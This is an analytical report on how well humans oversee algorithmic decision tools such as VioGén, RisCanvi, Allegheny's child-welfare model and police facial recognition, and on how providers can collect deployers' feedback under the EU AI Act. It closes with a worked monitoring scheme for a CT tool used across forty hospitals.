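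The system's own results make it less clear that officers showed automation bias by leaving 95% of VioGén's risk levels unchanged. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes a validation study of 407 cases. VioGén had rated 211 women as having no appreciable risk, and only three of them reported new violence within three months. An officer with perfect foresight would therefore have raised the risk level in three cases, fewer than 1% of the 407. Officers who changed 5% of the levels would have changed about 20.

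This calculation does not show that the officers judged well, because they may have raised the level in the wrong 20 cases. It also leaves out violence that women did not report, and cases in which an officer should have raised a low level to a medium one. It covers only three months, and in the same study the number of women who reported new violence rose from 20 after three months to 49 after six.

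The reason officers so rarely intervene is also uncertain. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that officials follow algorithms to protect themselves, since anyone who contradicts the system has to justify doing so and takes the blame if things go wrong. This seems to explain prisons better than VioGén, where police officers can only raise the risk level, which ought to be the safe choice for a worried official. Workload may matter more, because police had to reassess medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk ones every 60. Eticas Foundation cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload.

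Martínez Cristóbal concludes that human oversight of such systems is ineffective in practice, but he bases this on laws, audits and earlier research, not on observing officials at work. He also cites a claim that workers accept 70% to 90% of algorithmic recommendations, even when the errors are obvious. That figure covers workers in general, so it is weak evidence about Spanish police.

An override log can also miss judgements that officers make before the system produces a score. The two police officers whom Martínez Garay's team interviewed said that nearly every indicator requires some interpretation, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, get a higher risk level and then accept it. The log would record this as agreement. To catch such cases, the police would have to keep every version of the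 form, including answers changed after the officer saw the level.

The 95% figure is now out of date. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* set up a new protocol in January 2025. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model drops the "not appreciated" level. In October 2025 the ministry was still publishing statistics on the system in *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género*, but no newer override rate seems to be public.

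RisCanvi estimates several risks for prisoners in Catalonia, including violent reoffending. The Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff changed its result in about 3.2% of cases. Such a low rate of changes is more worrying here because Martínez Garay finds that the tool identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but gives many high ratings to people who do not reoffend violently. Even so, a prisoner with a real 30% risk will probably not reoffend, so staff would not be making a mistake by leaving that person's rating unchanged.

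Prison staff can also accept a rating and then decline to act on it, such as by recommending leave for someone rated high-risk. A record of changed ratings would not show this form of oversight. The Catalan government publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, and an external audit of the tool came out in 2024, so outsiders can check the tool much more easily than they can check its overseers.

Poland's system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. A rate this low strongly suggests that the right to override made little difference, unless the profiles were almost perfect. Critics pointed to staff's lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. In 2018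 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis for the scheme's rules on personal data, not to the staff's performance, and the government ended the scheme the following year.

### When the Allegheny tool showed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, let researchers study more than override rates. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator, which the county calls screening the case in. Since August 2016, the workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Two models predict whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the child again, and the screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. In the period studied, a placement score of 18 or more made the case a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could reject only with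 a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been feeding wrong information into the models. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so the calculation could omit a family's past contact with child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score each worker had seen with the one the models should have produced. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

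The workers took some account of the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but they chose different cases. They screened in 58% of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label before the launch, and 71% afterwards.

Workers also followed wrong scores less closely than correct ones. They screened in 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those whose label was wrong. The pattern was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They screened in cases that should have been labelled mandatory about as often as those the tool had correctly labelled mandatory, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

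If a fifth of the mandatory labels were wrong, workers would have rejected 43% of the wrong labels and about 32% of the correct ones. That gives a d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.3, so the first result is weaker than it sounds. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for the scores that were too low. Workers therefore seem to have been much better at noticing danger the tool had underestimated than at dismissing danger it had overestimated.

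A "correct" score in this study is only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators found. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a welfare case for more than half of those where that score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that workers were responding to real problems, but it covers only families that an investigator visited. Calls that workers wrongly screened out led to no visit, so there was no finding to compare.

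The researchers could not test why the workers did so well, but suggest two likely reasons. The workers could still listen to the caller and look up the county's records, so they could see the real history when the model received a false zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. New staff who have always worked with the tool might depend on it more.

The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the figures used to calculate a score, but might also have trusted those figures and stopped looking at the records. A provider could test for both effects by planting errors in a simulation. In the real system, workers corrected many individual cases, but the county did not learn from these corrections that its software was broken.

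The study covers the tool's first version, which the county used until November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Methodology V2* (2019). The department's undated page *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the county has used the tool since 2016. In a survey included in the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), call workers generally considered the tool easy to use, but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. Some distrust may have been healthy, given what the study of wrong scores found.

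Even a very good log could not have shown the county what workers thought about each score. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used the Allegheny tool. They found that workers' reliance on the tool depended partly on details about the family that the model lacked, and partly on pressure from the organisation. Two workers could therefore accept the same score for different reasons, and only one of them might have checked it.

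### Watching police check facial recognition alerts

Observers can also see how a group of people reaches a decision. In the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex describe six police trials they observed in 2018 and 2019. Software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a list of wanted people and sent an alert when it found a possible match. Operators compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible, and officers on the street could then stop the person and check their identity.

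The observers were able to analyse 42 alerts:

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Operators judged it credible, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was correct | 8 |

News reports said that the system was wrong 81% of the time. That figure comes from counting all 34 unconfirmed matches as errors, although nobody checked the identity of 20 of those people. Officers checked 22 people, and 14 of those matches (64%) were wrong.

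Operators accepted at least 14 wrong matches, which matters more for human oversight. Even if all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, they caught at most 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53%. The true rate could be lower, because some of the rejected matches may have been correct. The estimate is also very uncertain because there were so few alerts.

Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that police tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, although operators were supposed to assess it first. A log that recorded only "credible" or "not credible" would not have shown this. The finding suggests changing the rules, for example by forbidding officers to approach anyone until an operator has confirmed the match, rather than improving the pictures on the screen.

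These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the technology has changed a lot. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested newer software for the police in 2023. With a list of 10,000 people and the recommended setting, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and produced a false alert for about one in 6,000 others. The Metropolitan Police, which has used live facial recognition in regular operations since 2020, reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025.

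Neither of these later evaluations measured how well operators reject a wrong match. The laboratory tested the software, and ten false alerts in a year are too few to estimate reliably how often operators catch them. Operators now see wrong matches so rarely that they may have become worse at spotting them, as people often do with rare targets. To find out, the police would probably have to plant false alerts, with a safeguard so that officers never stop anyone because of one.

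### Eight tutors over three months

Each of the police trials lasted one day, which is too short to find out how people feel about overseeing a system once the work has become routine. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students used an AI assistant to discuss and solve weekly exercises. As well as teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

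The study examined how the tutors experienced the task, including whether they found it interesting, manageable and worthwhile. It did not measure how well they performed or how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A clumsy hint in a statistics exercise also does much less harm than a missed bleed, but the psychological conditions may be similar in more serious work. Overseers who find the task pointless are probably less likely to keep checking carefully, so their experience can help explain a falling hit rate.

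One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings of the course team without joining the discussion. The tutors filled in four questionnaires over the term and attended one-hour workshops after six and twelve weeks. In each workshop, they wrote down their experiences individually, then worked in groups of four to sort them into themes. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which should have made it easier for tutors to complain.

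By the first workshop, tutors were calling the task tiring, boring and tedious. One said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Tutors mentioned the task less and less in the weekly meetings as the term went on, though a log of completed reviews could easily have looked normal the whole time.

In week nine, the researchers added five features to the interface, based on design considerations from the 2025 workshops with student graders. They also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that its explanations were shorter and its hints revealed less of the answer.

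| Change | What it allowed | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and similar criteria | Seven valued the control, but the task still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Showing a conversation to the other tutors with a comment | It created a sense of community, and some wanted to include students |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
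| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to an anonymous student, who could not reply | Some used it for more direct corrections, but it did little to connect them with students |
| New instructions for the assistant | Seeing their comments change its behaviour | It gave the task more purpose, but it happened only once |

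The filter and the sharing feature helped most, but both carry risks for error detection that the study could not measure. Tutors liked to use the filter to find stimulating conversations, but a dull conversation may contain a serious mistake. The course produced 2,493 interactions, far more than eight people could read properly, so the mistakes they could find depended largely on which interactions they chose. In high-risk work, an organisation should probably let overseers choose some cases and assign others at random.

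Sharing cases can help overseers agree on what counts as an error, but they may also start to copy each other's opinions. Before the feature existed, the tutors had been exchanging anonymised conversations through private channels, which the researchers learned only by talking to them. Knowing this, the course team could provide a proper place for such discussions and control who saw the students' words.

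Even after the changes, the tutors could not see whether their corrections mattered, which was their biggest problem. Seven of them raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before they affected students, so the assistant changed only once, in week nine. One tutor noticed the change, but tutors still could not connect specific comments with specific improvements. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this, because the problem lies in how the organisation uses the comments.

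The questionnaires and the workshops did not always agree:

- **Interest:** In the workshops, tutors complained that oversight was repetitive, but their questionnaire answers showed no clear difference in stimulation between oversight and ordinary tutoring.
- **Contact with others:** In the second workshop, tutors praised the new sense of community. Yet all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so.
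- **Burden:** Tutors talked less about the workload after the changes, but their ratings of how tolerable the task was fell somewhat.
- **Competence:** Ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth, although all eight still said that they could not see their impact.

Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing feature may have made tutors more aware of how little contact the task otherwise offered, so they rated it more harshly. The task may have seemed less tolerable because it was the end of term, when the tutors had more work of their own. People may also be more positive in a group, or the questions may not have fit the task well. For instance, "solving problems that have no obvious correct answer" counts as stimulating in the questionnaire, but the tutors found this uncertainty frustrating.

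Ratings from eight people are too uncertain to settle the matter. An organisation might have concluded from the questionnaire alone that the sharing feature had failed, or missed the lower ratings if it had held only the workshops. Using both takes little effort, and repeating them would make sense because the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface and may partly have been responding to its novelty.

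The tutors were also unsure what they should correct. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Several wanted common guidance so that their judgements would be fair. As in the earlier experiments with recruiters and graders, nobody can calculate a hit rate until someone has defined what counts as an error. The interface can display that definition and show tutors where they disagree, but the people responsible for the course have to decide how the assistant should behave.

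## How deployers' feedback can be collected and used

Deployers hold most of the records of real use, but usually only the provider can change the interface. For example, clinicians at one hospital might keep mistaking an empty result box for a negative result. The company that sells the CT tool can fix the box for every hospital, but only if it hears about the problem.

### The legal route from the hospital to the provider

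Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and to inform the provider "where relevant", according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. If deployers have reason to think that the system may be unsafe even when people follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

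The provider writes the instructions for use, so it can influence what feedback it gets. If the CT tool's manual only tells hospitals to contact the support desk about faults, the provider will probably hear mostly about crashes. If the manual asks for override data every quarter, the provider may learn how clinicians use the tool. But hospitals have to send feedback only "where relevant", which gives them a lot of discretion to send nothing.

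Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. The provider must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is probably not enough. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14's requirements on human oversight. Although Article 72 does not mention overseers, a provider that monitors only the tool's accuracy does not check whether clinicians can still oversee it.

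Some deployers will send less feedback because neither Article 26(5) nor Article 72 covers the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, and banks can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Reports are usually due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A provider that changes the interface after an accident without first informing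 them could break this rule.

For medical devices such as the CT tool, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. A death after a missed bleed would normally be reported through the system for medical devices.

Serious incidents are also a poor measure of oversight. If the tool misses a bleed and the clinician catches it in time, there is no incident to report, even though the case shows that the tool failed and oversight worked. If the clinician also misses it but the patient recovers anyway, there may be nothing to report either.

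### When the duties apply, and what guidance exists

Article 26(5) applies from December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other deployer duties. It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply, because the 2026 amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains them. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker of digital regulation, treats them as binding since 2 August 2026 on providers of many systems covered by EU product laws.

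This reading seems doubtful because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of a model, so a hospital could buy another copy of an unchanged CT tool in 2029 without bringing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Feedback on many older tools will depend on contracts and goodwill for years.

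The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers still need a plan, but they can tailor it to their organisation. That is reasonable, since an insulin pump and a recruitment tool need different data. However, two providers of similar tools may collect such different data on overseers that a regulator cannot compare them. The guidance may also appear only three months before the first duties begin. According to a list on IPEX, a platform for exchanging parliamentary documents in the EU, guidelines on post-market monitoring and on deployers' obligations are in preparation.

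The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents, and took comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

Medical device makers already have a useful model in EU guidance from December 2025. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises the guidance, under which makers plan how to collect data proactively, then use the results to improve design and usability, among other things. Article 72(4) lets the CT tool's provider add the AI monitoring to its existing device monitoring system if this gives equivalent protection.

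### The manager who bought the system and the clinician who uses it

When a provider asks a hospital for feedback, the manager who bought the system often answers. The manager knows what the tool costs and whether waiting times have fallen, but may never have used it on a night shift. Managers who recommended the purchase may also be reluctant to call it a mistake. The clinician knows that the images take twenty seconds to open and that colleagues stop opening them when the queue is long.

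*Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) found that senior managers viewed their hospital's safety climate more positively than frontline workers did. The study was not about AI, but a provider that speaks only to managers will probably hear a more positive account of oversight than frontline workers would give.

A clinician can also be wrong, for example by blaming the tool for a delay caused by the hospital's network, and the manager may know that a repair is already under way. It is best to ask both about the same facts. If the manager believes that clinicians have four minutes per scan and the clinicians say two, the provider has learned something important about the hospital, whoever is right.

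### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Who answers | What it reveals | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report button in the interface | The overseer, during a case | Wrong outputs and confusing displays, with the case attached | Cheap to build, but someone has to read the reports | Leaves out errors that the overseer did not notice or had no time to report |
| Short survey after a shift | Overseers who are willing to reply | Workload, doubts and checks they skipped | Low | People with strong opinions reply more often |
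| Interviews and site visits | A few overseers at work | Workarounds, habits and pressure from managers | High | Managers may choose cooperative staff, and people are more careful when watched |
| User panel | The same small group over months | Reactions to planned changes | Moderate | Members become unusually expert and may grow loyal to the provider |
| Shared logs | Nobody, because the software records the data | Times, overrides and the order of steps | High at first, then low | Actions appear without the reasons for them |
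| Incident and complaint reports | Managers, safety staff and affected people | Harm that someone noticed and linked to the system | Low to receive, high to investigate | Leaves out near misses and harm with no known cause |

A report button is most useful if it takes a few seconds to use and attaches the case automatically. In *Cranky Comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the comments hospital staff typed when overriding automatic alerts. Of the 120 alert rules they examined, each with at least ten comments, 62 were broken. Ranking the rules by number of comments was no better than chance at finding the broken ones, but a simple search for words expressing irritation worked fairly well. A provider that only counts reports may therefore miss problems that reading them would reveal.

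Interviews and visits can explain things that logs do not, such as why nobody uses a control. To reduce selection bias, the provider should choose staff at random from the rota and include a night shift. It should also consider how it takes notes, because recording may make people speak less naturally. Faas and colleagues did not record the weekly meetings of the tutors who oversaw a university's AI assistant, to keep the discussions natural. They recorded only the workshops, where the tutors knew that the task itself was the subject.

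A panel is useful for design questions, such as which of two screens is clearer. It is a poor way to estimate how many overseers have a problem, because its members have spent far more time thinking about the tool than their colleagues have. Replacing a third of the panel every year would reduce this difference.

Affected people need to know that a system was involved before they can complain about it. Article 26(11) will require deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Someone who is refused a benefit may then complain about the system, but will rarely know whether the official checked its output.

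### Whether satisfied overseers perform better

The easiest question to ask overseers is whether they like the interface, but liking it may be weak evidence that they can use it effectively. Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations among Usability Measures* (2007) analysed the raw data from 73 usability studies and found a correlation of only 0.164 (95% confidence interval 0.102 to 0.226) between satisfaction and effectiveness, which includes measures such as errors.

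A correlation of 0 means that satisfaction is no guide to performance, and 1 means that it is a perfect guide. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people also performs better with a probability of:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = 0.164, this gives about 55%, only a little better than tossing a coin.

How closely satisfaction ratings track other usability measures depends on when people give them. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) compared data from 90 usability tests. Correlations between measures such as errors, completion and satisfaction ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 when people rated each task separately, but only from 0.16 to 0.24 when they rated the whole test at the end. If scores are normally distributed, two measures would agree on which of two random results is better about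 65–70% of the time in the first case and 55–58% in the second. A provider that wants a satisfaction rating should ask about a particular case soon after the clinician has finished it.

Even the higher figures may be too optimistic for oversight. In most usability tests, people can tell whether they have succeeded, but a clinician who agrees with a false "no bleed" result does not notice the failure and so has no reason to be dissatisfied. In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

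Overseers' ratings of their own skill are not much more reliable. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues reviewed research on doctors in *Accuracy of Physician Self-Assessment Compared with Observed Measures of Competence* (2006). In 13 of 20 comparisons, doctors' self-ratings had little or no relationship with external assessments, or an inverse one.

Satisfaction still matters because people may avoid an interface they hate, and a sudden drop in ratings after an update is a good reason to look for a fault.

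### How much goes unreported

Voluntary reports show that a problem exists but usually not how common it is. The US General Accounting Office found in *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. The figure is out of date because the United States has since made some reports compulsory, but later medical research also found large gaps in reporting.

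*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, compared harm to older patients with hospitals' internal reports and found that the reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harmful events. Staff had not considered many of the missed events reportable. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) pooled 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of medicines' side effects went unreported. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

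Reports about AI devices also seem to cover problems with the machines much more than problems with how people use them. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues analysed 266 safety reports that the FDA received between 2015 and 2021 about devices with machine learning. Only 7% concerned problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm. It seems likely that staff readily report a broken scanner but report their own misreading of a score much less often, especially when the misreading has no visible consequences, though mistakes in use may really be that rare.

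People are particularly bad at reporting that something is missing. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at a Boston hospital that reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients on a heart drug. The alert stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code, and nobody noticed for years. If a software update stopped the CT tool from marking bleeds at the edge of the scan, clinicians might not notice either.

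A provider can estimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose specialists reread a random sample of scans and find 40 wrong outputs. According to the log, clinicians overrode 28 of these and used the report button for ten of the 28, so the reports cover a quarter of the errors. Clinicians noticed another 18 errors without reporting them, and missed the remaining 12. Making the button easier to use could lead clinicians to report some of the 18, but it would not help with the 12 they missed, which matter most for oversight.

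A hospital that sends many reports may have a worse system than other hospitals, or it may have more conscientious staff, so ranking hospitals by how many reports they send would penalise those that report problems diligently.

### What deployers have said about their own systems

Deployers have published little about their oversight tools. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems, and did not know whether about a third of those in use performed as expected. For those systems, they could hardly have told a provider whether its interface worked. The survey relied on self-reports and covered AI in general, not just high-risk systems.

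The European Society of Radiology surveyed users in *Current Practical Experience with Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Radiology* (2022). Of the 690 radiologists who replied, 276 had used AI in clinical work. Among the 185 who used it for diagnosis, about 76% considered its results generally reliable, but only 23% noticed a significant reduction in workload. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

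Regulatory sandboxes should be a good source of deployers' experiences, but AESIA's guide, which grew out of Spain's sandbox, relies on invented examples. It does not report which controls the participants tried or what their overseers thought of them. AESIA planned to update the guide after the Digital Omnibus, and a short appendix with this information would be valuable.

Some British public bodies publish records under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard that describe how people review their tools' output. These records show how the organisations intend oversight to work, but the organisations write them themselves, and an official who uses the tool might describe the oversight differently. No large survey seems to have asked overseers and managers in the same organisations about the same oversight tools.

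### A feedback scheme for forty hospitals

Suppose the provider of the CT tool has 40 hospitals as customers, and about 12 clinicians oversee the tool at each, for a total of about 480 overseers. The tool is wrong on about 5% of scans.

#### The baseline test

The provider first needs a baseline. It invites 48 clinicians from eight hospitals of different sizes and gives each a different set of 100 scans to review with the finished interface. Five of the tool's outputs in each set are wrong.

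The clinicians have 240 chances to catch an error. If they catch 168 (70%) and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the margin of error for the hit rate is about ±7 percentage points. If they also reject 2% of the correct outputs and every override reverses the outcome, they would reduce the errors per 1,000 scans from 50 to 34, of which 15 are errors they missed and 19 are errors they created. This is a useful improvement, but it leaves the provider little room for a rise in false alarms.

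#### Questions for clinicians and managers

Each clinician gets a one-minute survey about once a month, on a randomly chosen shift. The provider also interviews some clinicians and their managers.

| Who answers | Question | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, after a shift | "How many of the tool's results did you think were wrong today?" | If the number is higher than the overrides in the log, clinicians are not acting on some of their doubts |
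| Clinician, after a shift | "Was there a result you wanted to check more closely but didn't? What stopped you?" | It may reveal slow screens, interruptions or a lack of time |
| Clinician, after a shift | "Did anything on the screen turn out to mean something different from what you first thought?" | It identifies confusing displays |
| Clinician, in an interview | "Tell me about the last result you rejected. What happened next?" | It shows whether the correction reached the ward |
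| Clinician, in an interview | "What does a score of 0.8 mean?" | The provider can mark the answer right or wrong |
| Manager, in an interview | "How long does a clinician have for each scan at night?" | The provider can compare the answer with the log and with what clinicians say |
| Manager, in an interview | "What did you last change because a clinician reported a problem?" | It shows whether reports have any effect |

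The questions are about particular events because people remember those better than general impressions. They also avoid wording that praises the tool, such as "How helpful do you find our alerts?", which would suggest that the alerts are helpful.

#### Logs and sampling

Besides the displayed output, the software version, the times and the decision, the log for this scheme needs to record:

- whether the clinician opened the images before deciding
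- how many scans were waiting
- how many hours into the shift the decision came
- the clinician's role, such as radiologist or emergency doctor
- a code in place of the clinician's name, which changes every quarter.

Recording the length of the waiting list and the time of day lets the provider see whether people miss errors mainly when they are busy or tired. Recording a code for each clinician lets the provider see whether a problem affects most clinicians or only a few.

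The provider sorts the 40 hospitals by size and by whether a radiologist is present at night. Each quarter it draws ten at random from across these groups, without repeating a hospital within the year. Specialists reread 200 random scans from each of the ten, without seeing the tool's output or the clinician's decision. The 2,000 scans should include about 100 on which the tool was wrong. At three minutes per scan, the rereading takes 100 hours of specialists' time a quarter and is the most expensive part of the scheme.

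#### When to test again

The provider sets the limits before the first quarter's results arrive. If clinicians have caught 60 or fewer of the 100 errors, it repeats the test with clinicians:

| True hit rate | Chance that the limit triggers a retest |
|---|---|
| Still 70% | About 2% |
| Fallen to 60% | About 54% |
| Fallen to 55% | About 87% |

The rule rarely causes a needless retest and usually detects a large decline within one quarter, but it may take several quarters to detect a smaller one. These figures treat all 100 errors as independent, so the true chances will differ somewhat if some hospitals do much better than others.

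False alarms also need a limit. With a hit rate of 70%, clinicians would do more harm than good if they rejected more than 70 of the 1,900 correct outputs in the sample (about 3.7%). A limit of 55 false alarms gives a warning before that point.

An update that changes what clinicians see, or when they see it, should lead to a retest before the next quarterly figures are in. So should the same misunderstanding at three different hospitals, since it probably comes from the display.

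The provider should also check on hospitals that send no reports. If each hospital sends an average of four reports a quarter and they arrive independently, a given hospital has about a 1.8% chance of sending none that quarter. Among 40 hospitals, fewer than one on average would send none by chance. If five send none, the provider should phone them and ask whether the reporting button works and whether clinicians know about it.

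A retest should use new scans of similar difficulty and clinicians who did not take part in the baseline test. If the retest confirms that the hit rate has fallen, the provider can use the logs and interviews to look for the cause. A slow image viewer needs a technical repair, while a rota that leaves one minute per scan is for the hospital to change.

#### The reply

The university tutors could not see whether their comments mattered, so the provider should tell clinicians what it has done with their reports. Anyone who presses the button gets a short answer within two weeks, and everyone sees a note like this one in the interface after an update:

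> Clinicians at nine hospitals told us that an empty result box looked like a negative result. From 2 June, the box will read "not analysed". In a test, 14 of 15 clinicians understood the new wording. Six people also asked for a longer list of recent patients. We have not added it, because on small screens it would hide the newest scan.

The note includes a request that the provider turned down. People may accept a refusal with a reason more easily than no answer, and they can object if the reason is wrong. After a serious incident, the provider should check with the authorities before it announces or makes such a change.

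### Obstacles to honest feedback

Clinicians may worry that a report will count against them. Leaving out names does little to protect them if only three radiologists work nights at a small hospital, because the manager can guess who wrote the comment. An outside organisation could collect the replies, remove identifying details and combine those from small hospitals until each group covers at least ten people. NASA does something similar for pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States, who report problems to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA's analysts can phone the person with follow-up questions before they delete the contact details.

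Article 26(7) will also require employers to inform workers' representatives and affected staff before using a high-risk system at work. That would be a good time to explain who sees the feedback and to agree that managers will not use it to discipline anyone.

Data protection is a separate problem because logs contain information about patients as well as staff. Replacing names with codes does not make the data anonymous if someone can still link the codes to people. The provider can avoid much of the risk by having specialists reread the scans inside the hospital and send out only the results. Article 26(6) requires the hospital to keep logs for six months, and the hospital should also agree on a later date for deleting the data.

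Faas and colleagues found a workable way to use students' conversations in the tutors' study. The university told students at the start that tutors would review their anonymised conversations, and students could refuse to let the researchers use their data. The researchers published the questionnaire answers and workshop transcripts, but none of the students' conversations.

Companies sometimes use confidentiality to keep criticism private. Koppel and Kreda (2009), in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, criticised contracts that stopped American hospitals from openly discussing faults in their software. US rules have since barred makers of certified health record software from restricting most communication about usability and safety. A European hospital can ask for similar protection in its contract, so that its staff can describe faults to authorities,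 researchers and other hospitals. The provider can still keep its model and training data secret, because staff don't need either to explain that clinicians misread a score.

The hardest obstacle is probably the provider's interest in favourable results, because the provider chooses the questions and analyses the answers. Suppose 144 of 480 clinicians reply to a survey, and 115 of them (80%) say that they can always check a doubtful result. The provider could truthfully advertise that figure, but the true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 336 can check, to 94%, if all of them can. The provider should therefore publish the response rate, fix the wording and the limits in advance, and let an outside organisation draw the sample and hold the original data.

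Hospitals also have a reason not to report problems. If a hospital concludes that its clinicians cannot catch the tool's errors, it may have to suspend a system that it has paid for and that its rota depends on. A contract could reduce this disincentive by obliging the provider to pay for second readings, or to refund the fee, while the hospital cannot use the tool.
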